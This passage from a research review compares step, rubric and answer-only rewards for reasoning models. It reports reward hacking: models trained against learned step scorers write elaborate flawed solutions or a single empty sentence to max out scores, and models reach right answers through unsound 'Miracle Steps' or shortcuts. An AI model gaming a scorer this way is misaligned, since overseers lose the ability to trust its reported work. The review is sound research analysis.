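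However, the pairs differ in more than the graph. The model writes the preferred chain with the image and the correct answer in its prompt, and the rejected chain with neither. It can therefore learn to prefer chains with better conclusions, whatever their structure. The correct graph is also part of the input during preference training, so the model could compare each chain with that text instead of the image. In the building example, training pushes the model away from a chain even though its reasoning is consistent with the scene and reaches the right conclusion.

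Wang and colleagues trained five models on one collection of questions and tested them on seven other, out-of-distribution benchmarks. Their main comparison was with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred chains alone. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models are misled by language habits or visual illusions, the altered graphs added 2.5 to 7.5 points. On GQA, which they describe as requiring precise grounding of objects and relations, three models gained nothing and two gained 0.4 points. If the method mainly taught models to read relations more accurately, their GQA scores should have risen more.

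Wang and colleagues did not compare *SceneAlign* with answer-only reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent they tested is an earlier method that builds preference pairs based on whether the final answer is right. On the one model where they compared the two, *SceneAlign* scored 0.4 to 5.5 points higher in overall accuracy on the seven benchmarks.

### Comparing the steps with a reference

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) scores ordinary written reasoning steps. Its benchmark, CRYSTAL, has 6,372 questions about images, with an average of 11.6 reference steps per question. Four models, given the correct answers, wrote candidate steps. A program then merged the duplicates, and a fifth model and human annotators checked the result.

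To score a response, a program turns every step into a vector and pairs the model's steps with reference steps whose cosine similarity is at least 0.35. Precision P is the share of the model's steps that find a partner, and recall C is the share of reference steps that do. The step score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

In one example, a model correctly picks the middle of three game consoles as the smallest but writes that it is larger than the others. The step score is 0.15.

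The main pattern was omission rather than such contradictions. For 19 of the 20 models tested, precision was well above recall, so most of what they wrote matched the reference, but they left out much of what the reference contained. GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly and covered 48% of the reference steps. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking and treat it as a reasoning failure, but some of it may just be brevity. In one of their examples, a model solved a geometry problem with a short calculation and scored badly against a 31-step reference, even though a shorter route can be valid.

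False steps can also score highly. One model misread a chart, putting an average at 9.5% when it was 6.3%, and gave the wrong answer. It still matched every reference step and scored 0.857, because its steps covered the right topics in the right form. A person who judged 100 pairs of steps agreed with the program on 84% of them. For pairs with similarities between 0.35 and 0.7, agreement was only 64% to 68%.

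Barrios and Jin then used the step score as a reward. A right answer earns 0.65 + 0.35 F₁, while a wrong one earns at most 0.105. This is a mild form of gating, since good steps before a wrong answer keep 30% of their value. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in several ways:

| Training | Accuracy | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.85% | 0.480 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 44.30% | 0.429 |
| Step score added to the answer reward | 44.92% | 0.426 |
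| Gated step reward | 41.40% | 0.633 |
| Answer-only first, then gated step reward | 47.52% | 0.633 |

Adding the step score to the answer reward did not meaningfully improve either accuracy or the steps. The gated reward improved the steps, but by itself it left accuracy 2.9 points below answer-only training. Only the two-stage version beat answer-only training on accuracy, by 3.2 points.

The 3.2-point gap is too large to come from sampling error alone on 6,372 questions, but the training runs were unequal. The two-stage model trained for 4,200 steps, while the answer-only run became numerically unstable at step 1,500 and had to stop. A stable answer-only run of the same length might have closed some of the gap. The two-stage method also raised a second model, InternVL3.5-4B, from 37.61% to 45.76%, but Barrios and Jin report no answer-only run for it.

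The test was only partly out of distribution, since ScienceQA supplied about a fifth of the training questions and almost a third of the benchmark. The rise in the step score is less informative than the accuracy, because the reward used the same measure as the step score.

Two of Barrios and Jin's examples show how the steps can improve while the reasoning gets worse. Before training with the step reward, Qwen worked out the area of a rectangle with explicit numbers and correctly answered 200. Afterwards, it named the right operations but left out the calculations and answered 100. InternVL learned to cover all 12 reference steps in a puzzle about swapping objects, but miscounted the swaps, which it had counted correctly before. Raising the weight on the steps from 0.35 to 0.8 lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 82.7% to 74.8% and barely changed how many reference steps the model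 covered.

### Separate credit for each part

*SCOUT* (2026) uses separate process rewards and assigns credit to different segments of the reasoning, which also includes a three-dimensional description of the scene. With separate advantages for the graph and the answer, training could discourage response B's wrong graph while reinforcing its right answer.

That still wouldn't make the answer depend on the graph. *SCOUT*'s 3B model outperformed baseline models by 16.85% on general spatial benchmarks and 6.3% on complex spatial reasoning. Those figures combine the effects of 24,000 new training examples, the structured format and the process rewards, so they don't show how much the rewards contributed.

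Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) also argue in *ProSR* that training on outcomes or on example reasoning does too little to make models depend on the image. One of the problems they found during reinforcement learning was "spurious grounding", their term for reasoning that bypasses the visual evidence.

### One false relation under each score

Response B is a useful test of these designs. Suppose it names the mug and the laptop, draws both boxes correctly, writes "mug, right of, laptop" and then correctly answers "left".

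| Design | Treatment of the false relation |
|---|---|
| *Scene Graph Thinking* | Ignored, with full marks for both objects |
| Chen and colleagues, strict | No credit |
| Chen and colleagues, soft | 0.9 out of 1 with the similarities assumed above |
| Barrios and Jin | Probably full credit, since the wording is close to the true step |
| *SceneAlign* | Rejected, if a swapped graph produced it |

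The two measured gains over answer-only reinforcement learning come from *Scene Graph Thinking* and from Barrios and Jin. Their scores would not detect this error, so the gains can't have come from rewarding true relations directly. They may come from more careful attention to objects, from fuller reasoning, or partly from differences between training runs.

*Scene Graph Thinking* already has most of what a better experiment needs. Its answer-only model writes about the same objects in the same format, and its researchers have a judge that can check relations against an image. They could have the model write its relations explicitly, reward the true ones, and test on mirrored photographs. If accuracy then rose above the current version's, true relations would be adding something that well-placed boxes do not.

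## Rubrics and step scores in mathematics

Researchers were comparing rewards for steps with rewards for answers in mathematics by 2022, three years before Chen and colleagues rewarded models for their scene graphs. In the most favourable experiment so far, a small model was rewarded using a separate rubric for each problem. It solved 62.6% of competition problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% when only answers were rewarded. But a single AI model wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the solutions, and human annotators found a much smaller difference in how often right answers had sound reasoning. Some models trained with other step scorers have earned near-perfect scores while getting almost no answers right.

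### Early comparisons of steps and answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose written steps contain a mistake, according to human annotators. In one such case, the problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

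They also trained two reward models to score solutions. A process reward model learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned to predict only whether the final answer was correct.

| Starting point | Reward in reinforcement learning | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | Right answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few worked examples | Score from the answer-trained model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
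| Imitating human solutions | Right answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitating human solutions | Score from the answer-trained model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Score from the step-trained model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every row, a reward model also helped choose the final answer from 96 attempts.

Uesato and colleagues contrast the 12.4% trace error in the first row with the 3.8% in the last. They conclude that a low trace error requires feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitates such feedback. But those two models had different starting points. Among the three models that began by imitating human solutions, the plain answer reward did as well as the step reward. Annotators checked only 200 solutions per model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Human solutions are a form of step supervision, and once the model had learned from them, scoring its steps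 brought no further measurable gain.

Unexpectedly, the answer-trained reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar effect. It rewards a checker only for predicting outcomes and finds that the checker also gets better at judging individual steps.

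The type of supervision made no clear difference on new material. All of the models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong on pre-algebra problems from another collection.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. OpenAI had people mark 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

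Lightman and colleagues, though, used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. Their results show that a scorer can recognise good steps, but training a model against the scorer would also reward the model for finding steps that the scorer wrongly rates as good.

DeepSeek avoided such scorers for reasoning tasks in 2025. It trained its R1-Zero model only on rewards for right answers and correct formatting. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*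 (2026), the company had also tried process reward models early on, but gave them up partly because, outside narrow tasks, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct.

### Right answers from unsound solutions

R1-Zero's accuracy doesn't measure how many of its right answers followed from its reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained with an answer-only reward.

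The term Miracle Step refers to a correct result that appears without a valid derivation. In one short example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line gives *x* as 73, which is correct. In a longer example, the model must find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 with no explanation. This is the right pair, but the model checks it only for *n* = 1 before declaring it the only solution.

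Four annotators sorted the model's unsound solutions with right answers into six types.

| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and asserting the rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing the right value after a derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
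| Unverified assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

All six make a trace invalid, but some are more serious than others. A student who forgets to rule out *x* = 0 may still understand the problem well. A Miracle Step is more serious because the written reasoning doesn't show where the answer came from.

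Mang and colleagues looked for the source by having the model answer with no written reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other unsound solutions. Over all the problems in each of the four benchmarks, the figure ranged from 33% to 73%. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

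The researchers think memorisation during the model's original training probably contributed to the results. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve without writing anything down, and that the range of possible answers is too large for guessing. They add that a model that was guessing would have done much worse on a benchmark whose answers include formulas and functions. They call the model's results comparable across benchmarks, though the highest figure is more than twice the lowest.

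They also state that the link to memorisation is correlational. In a Miracle Step, the model reaches the right answer despite a failed derivation, so these steps will tend to appear on problems where the model can get the answer some other way. That could be memory, but it could also be a good estimate or a calculation inside the network. Repeating the probe on problems published after the model's training data was collected would help distinguish these explanations.

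Whatever the source, an answer-only reward gives such a solution full marks.

### A rubric for each problem

The alternative reward needed a rubric for every training problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these 10-point rubrics. The researchers' template gives 1 point for naming a strategy, 6 for working out the required properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. The criteria must describe observable actions, such as writing the distance formula correctly, and can't use words like "rigor". A rubric must also accept any valid method. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference answer.

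Gemini then scored a varied set of solutions against the rubrics, and a second copy of Qwen3-4B learned to reproduce those scores. This copy, the rubric reward model, reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The score divided by 10 is the reward, which completely replaced the answer-only reward.

The rubric reward model had an F₁ score of 0.693 for finding unsound solutions, compared with 0.381 for an existing process reward model and 0.549 for an untrained model given a general list of the six error types. Of the solutions with right answers that the rubric reward model gave full marks, 17.6% were still unsound.

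Two versions of Qwen3-4B, one for each reward, then trained on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning.

| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

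The competition has 30 problems, so the second row corresponds to a large rise, from 8 problems to about 19. The rubric-trained model was also ahead on the other three benchmarks. But the measure counts a problem as solved even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, so it shows which problems the model can solve at all and is weak evidence of how far to trust a single solution.

### Who decided that a solution was sound

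Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged soundness. Its instructions listed the same six error types that the rubrics were designed to catch. Unlike the answer-only model, the rubric-trained model had therefore learned to satisfy an imitation of the judge that later assessed it.

Mang and colleagues checked for bias by having people assess solutions from both models. Each model made four attempts per question, and the annotators assessed those with correct answers.

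| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Unsound according to Gemini | 185 (45.9%) | 204 (44.6%) |
| Unsound according to annotators | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |
| Sound according to annotators | 251 | 304 |

Gemini was stricter than the annotators on both models by similar margins, so this check gives no evidence that it favoured the rubric-trained model. The annotators judged about a quarter of the solutions Gemini rejected to be sound.

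The training result looks more modest on the same figures. The rubric-trained model produced 21% more sound solutions, but mainly because it got more answers right. Its right answers were unsound only 4.2 percentage points less often, with a standard error of about 3.3 points even if every solution is treated as independent. At four attempts per question, its right answers were therefore not clearly more likely to be sound.

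The annotators didn't check the results from 1,024 attempts, where it matters most if the judge accepts an unsound solution. Gemini, the judge, accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people found unsound, or 3%. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, all through unsound reasoning. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that it accepts at least one, and the problem then counts as solved. This could inflate both models' scores.

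The reported 71% fall in Miracle Steps, from 175 to 50, has a different weakness. The count leaves out every solution to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because the researchers reasoned that the reward could not have corrected those cases. But a model trained on rubric scores will get more perfect scores, including undeserved ones, so the exclusion probably removes more unsound solutions from its count than from the other model's. It also removes the clearest sign of reward hacking, which is an unsound solution with full marks.

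Some types of error became more common, including irrelevant errors, which rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer solutions, which leave more room for slips. One of their examples supports this. The task is to undo six rounds of a procedure that reflects a point, shifts it and reflects it again. The answer-only model mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds, but its answer was right because any two rounds cancel out. The rubric-trained model proved that two rounds cancel, concluded correctly that six do too, and then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary final check. The judge recorded an error in both solutions, although the second contains a complete and correct argument. The reasoning may therefore have improved more than the share of unsound solutions suggests.

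It also isn't clear that the rubrics themselves produced the gain. Gemini is a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B, and its scores might have helped without any rubric. The researchers say testing this would have been too expensive, at around 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one. They also point out that they tested only mathematics, and that their reward model stayed fixed during training, so it may have misjudged new kinds of solution as the trained model changed.

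### High scores for wrong solutions

A fixed scorer is especially risky when nothing else limits the reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They used two openly available scorers, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, and tracked the model's actual accuracy alongside the score.

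| Scorer | Score after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Above 0.8 out of 1 | At most 3% to 4% |
| Qwen, 7B | 1.0 | 0% |

With the Skywork scorer, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Training raised its average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. To find out how much of this gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics, which lowered the average to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% can't have come from correct reasoning, since the training run produced almost no right answers.

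With the Qwen scorer, the model ended up writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This scorer checks for the first mistake, and the sentence contains none. A rubric that awards points for each required result would give this response almost none. Lightman and colleagues' method of multiplying probabilities has the same weakness as the Qwen scorer, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose marks.

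Before any training against the two scorers, rephrasing an ordinary solution had little effect on their scores, changing them by 0.02 or less on average. They were less consistent about logic. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the average score by only 0.32 for the Qwen scorer and 0.20 for a larger Skywork one. The paper's text describes this result differently, with Skywork usually catching the mismatch and Qwen usually missing it. Either way, at least one scorer often approved a solution to the wrong problem.

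The training experiment was an extreme case. The model was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so even a perfect scorer would have had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce. There was also no answer reward to counteract the scorer's mistakes, and 3% to 4% of a 30-problem competition is about one problem. The experiment doesn't show how a stronger model would behave with a mixture of rewards, but it does show that these scores can approach their maximum while accuracy stays near zero. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that optimising visible reasoning against a learned step scorer can raise its score without making it truthful.

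### Checking the calculations with a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models can be gamed because they are learned, which brings back a problem that automatic answer checks had removed. It recommends checking steps with a program instead. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used a simple check of this kind to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same grade-school math dataset that Uesato and colleagues had used.

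Their process reward is the share of the model's steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared it with an answer-only reward and with mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions but assessed the reasoning's validity on only 45.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
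| None (untrained model) | 33.13% | 0.56 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% answer | 49.30% | |
| 50% process, 50% answer | 57.40% | |
| 90% process, 10% answer | 61.10% | 0.60 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above the answer-only reward. Palandye and colleagues write in their summary that it also gave more valid steps, but in their table it ranks lowest for validity. Only 10 of its 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 for the answer-only reward and 27 for the mixture with 90% process reward.

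The way the reward works helps explain this. It comes from a program that compares numbers, so fluent writing doesn't raise the score, but the program also can't check whether the steps fit together. The process-only model wrote the longest solutions, which differed from the reference length by about six and a half steps on average and often contained repetitions or contradictions. It could earn partial credit for a correct calculation anywhere in the text. The last calculation in these problems normally gives the answer, so the process reward also partly rewards the answer.

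All of these figures come from single training runs, as the researchers point out. A small answer reward may have kept the reasoning coherent, but the increase from 10 to 27 valid solutions needs to be repeated with more runs and more than 45 questions. The low accuracy with 10% process reward has no convincing explanation and may be partly due to chance.

### Right answers by unintended methods

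Rewarding only the final answer would do little harm if right answers usually came from sound solutions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how often they do when large models solve mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing or searching, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test.

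Their panel of three AI judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems as hacks, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Among right answers to the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of hacks, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Most of the hacks in physics were guessed formulas, while in chemistry the model more often guessed the answer and checked only that it fitted the information given.

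These figures depend on a judging panel that often disagrees with people. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At those error rates, the panel would report too many hacks whenever the true share is below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber missed hacks. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are all lower bounds therefore doesn't follow. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, but the lower rates for the stronger models could still be too high.

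A hack can also be sound. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces number theory with a search. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The method avoids the skill the problem was meant to test, but it supports its answer with valid reasoning, which a Miracle Step does not.

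In the study's most informative experiment, the researchers told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem they couldn't solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems answered correctly without a shortcut also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. That share should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing. So for many of the hardest questions, the models could reach the answer only by a shortcut. In training, an answer-only reward would reinforce those shortcuts because the models would have no sound solutions to reinforce instead.

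### Can answer-only rewards improve the reasoning?

When a model can produce sound solutions, a reward based only on the final answer can favour them without scoring the steps. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a simplified version of GRPO.

Let *p* be the share of a model's chains of thought that are sound. A sound chain leads to a right answer with probability α, and an unsound one with probability β. For a large group of responses, the average advantages are

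$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on average makes sound chains more likely and unsound ones less likely. For example, suppose 20% of chains are sound, and that sound chains give a right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Sound chains get an average advantage of +0.97 and unsound ones get −0.24.

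This result holds only on average, and an unsound chain that reaches the right answer still gets an advantage of +1.18, the same as a sound chain with a right answer. The result also depends entirely on the gap between α and β, which was zero in the group of four responses about the mug and the laptop. That is why the answer-only reward did not favour right graphs overall in that group. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce unsound chains if a model's existing biases happen to produce right answers.

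Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answer-only rewards. The usual measure counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is right. By that measure, the original model catches up if both get enough attempts, which has led some researchers to argue that this training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be sound, and the trained model then stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the original model's training data was collected, so it can't have memorised them.

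There was little difference on two easier benchmarks and none on a third that contains many physics problems. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a judge this small may miss subtle errors. They also tested few models.

In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first steps and kept rising. Late in training, the model got nearly all of the easier questions right, but a substantial share of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. Progress would slow on these questions because an answer-only reward has no effect once every response in a group is right. A step score or rubric can still favour the sound solutions if it detects the flaws in the others.

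In other experiments, reasoning got worse under answer-only rewards. In Palandye and colleagues' small model, valid solutions fell from 25 out of 45 to 18. In the vision-language model that Kancheti and colleagues trained on spatial questions, contradictions between reasoning and answer more than tripled. The gap between α and β may explain part of the disagreement between experiments. When the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, a flawed derivation rarely reaches it unless the model already has the answer from somewhere else. On a spatial question with two options, a flawed chain is right about half the time even if the model guesses, so an answer-only reward does much less to encourage careful reasoning. Intermediate rewards should therefore add more on multiple-choice questions about images than on competition mathematics, as long as the scorer can recognise a false step.

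## The 2020 test of whether visual grounding caused the gains

Rewarding a model for describing a scene correctly may raise its accuracy even if the correctness of the description makes no difference. Repeating the training with wrong descriptions is one way to check. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a check of this kind on an older type of model, which other researchers had trained to rely on the parts of an image that people marked as relevant. This is called visual grounding. Accuracy on a difficult test rose from 40% to between 48% and 49% when the training used the relevant regions, and it rose just as much when the training used irrelevant or random ones.

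### Training a model to use the right regions

The model, UpDn, came before today's vision-language models and writes no reasoning. An object detector picks out regions of the image and turns each one into a vector. The model then uses the question to weight the regions and chooses an answer from a fixed list of more than a thousand.

Models like this often learned to answer without the image. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of questions that begin with "what sport". The answer to about 40% of them is "tennis", so a model can do fairly well by always answering "tennis".

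The VQA-CP dataset penalises this habit. Its makers sorted the questions in an existing collection, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped questions that shared a type and an answer, and assigned each group to either the training set or the test set. As a result, an answer that is common for one type of question in training tends to be rare for that type in the test. For yes-or-no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in the test.

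Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to improve results on VQA-CP with human attention maps. To make these maps, people had looked at blurred images and sharpened the areas they needed to answer the question. A region's human score is

$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

where E_in is the average importance on the map inside the region's box and E_out is the average outside it. The model's own score for a region measures how sensitive the correct answer is to it:

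$$S(a, v_i) = \left(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid \text{image, question})\right)^{\top} \mathbf{1}$$

This is the sum of the rates at which the probability of answer *a* changes with each number in the region's vector v_i. HINT penalises the model for every pair of regions that it ranks in the opposite order from people. With maps for only about 6% of the data, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the gain to better grounding and described the model as "right for the right reasons".

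Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), doesn't need a full ranking. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to the most influential important one. It also penalises the model if wrong answers are sensitive to that important region. For example, a model may call a bathroom a bedroom because bathrooms are rare in the training images and bedrooms are common. SCR would then reduce the sink's influence on the answer "bedroom".

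SCR reached 49.5% when Wu and Mooney took the important objects from people's written explanations. Taking the nouns from each question and answer instead found only 57% of those objects, but SCR still reached 48.5%, so the quality of the regions didn't seem to matter much.

### Wrong regions, same accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with three kinds of wrong region. For the irrelevant regions, they reversed the ranking by replacing each human score *s* with 1 − *s*, so a mug that people scored 0.9 would get 0.1 and a wall they scored 0.2 would get 0.8. For the fixed random regions, they drew each score at random between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training. For the third kind, they drew new random scores in every pass through the data.

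The results are averages over five training runs:

| Regions used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training set | SCR, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

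The differences between relevant and wrong regions were not statistically significant. That alone wouldn't prove the versions equal, but they differ by at most 0.2 points, while the gain in question is 8 to 9 points.

Training on relevant regions had some effect on grounding. HINT's sensitivity scores had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the human scores when it trained on relevant regions, compared with about 0.05 when it trained on random regions and 0.01 for UpDn. But even with relevant regions, 70% of HINT's right answers and 80% of SCR's depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

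### Forgetting the training answers

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from regularisation: the extra objective kept the model from fitting the training answers too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. A model that had lost some of its bias toward "no" would do better on a test where "yes" is more common, regardless of which parts of the image it used.

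The results by type of answer fit this explanation:

| Training | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in yes-or-no questions. Counting, which requires the model to find objects, barely changed.

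Relevant regions may have helped, despite the equal totals in the table. On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with relevant regions than with random ones, but it lost this advantage on yes-or-no questions. Any benefit was small, because SCR with relevant regions scored only 0.8 points above UpDn on the "other" questions.

If regularisation was the cause, an objective that didn't involve regions at all should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

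$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for measuring how far the model's scores *p* are from the target scores *y*. The weight λ is 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix. When a model already fits its training data, the second term pushes down hardest on the answers with the highest scores, such as an overconfident "no".

Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% on the test, about the same as HINT and SCR. The penalty also reduced accuracy less than they did on the ordinary VQA v2 questions, where the answer frequencies are the same in training and testing. On those questions, UpDn scored 64.4%, the model with the new penalty 62.6%, and HINT and SCR with relevant regions 61.3%. Better grounding should have raised accuracy on these questions as well as on the first test.

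Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight improvement on VQA v2. Shrestha and colleagues could reproduce it only by continuing to train on all the questions, including those without attention maps. When they trained only on the questions with maps, as they had for VQA-CP, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily.

### A test that random guesses could beat

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan then worked with another group to examine the VQA-CP dataset itself in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020). They wrote a program that ignored the image and used only the first few words of the question. It guessed at random, giving more weight to answers that had been rarer in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, more than any published method they compared it with, but almost none of the "other" questions. The dataset also had no separate validation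 set, so many researchers had tuned their models on the test questions.

Teney and colleagues also pointed out that the training questions with human attention maps had answers closer to those in the test set. This, rather than regularisation, could explain HINT's gain whatever regions it used. But the zeroing penalty also worked on randomly chosen questions, so the large gain doesn't require this similarity.

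### Later replications

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, repeated the irrelevant-region test with HINT and another method that uses human attention. Both methods did almost as well with irrelevant regions as with relevant ones.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, then found a method that passes the test. They trained the model to answer correctly from only the important regions, to be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones, and to give unimportant regions little weight. They also aligned the model's importance scores with the human ones. Their tests again changed the answer frequencies, but they used separate data for tuning.

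| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's objective | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR's objective | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random importance labels | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

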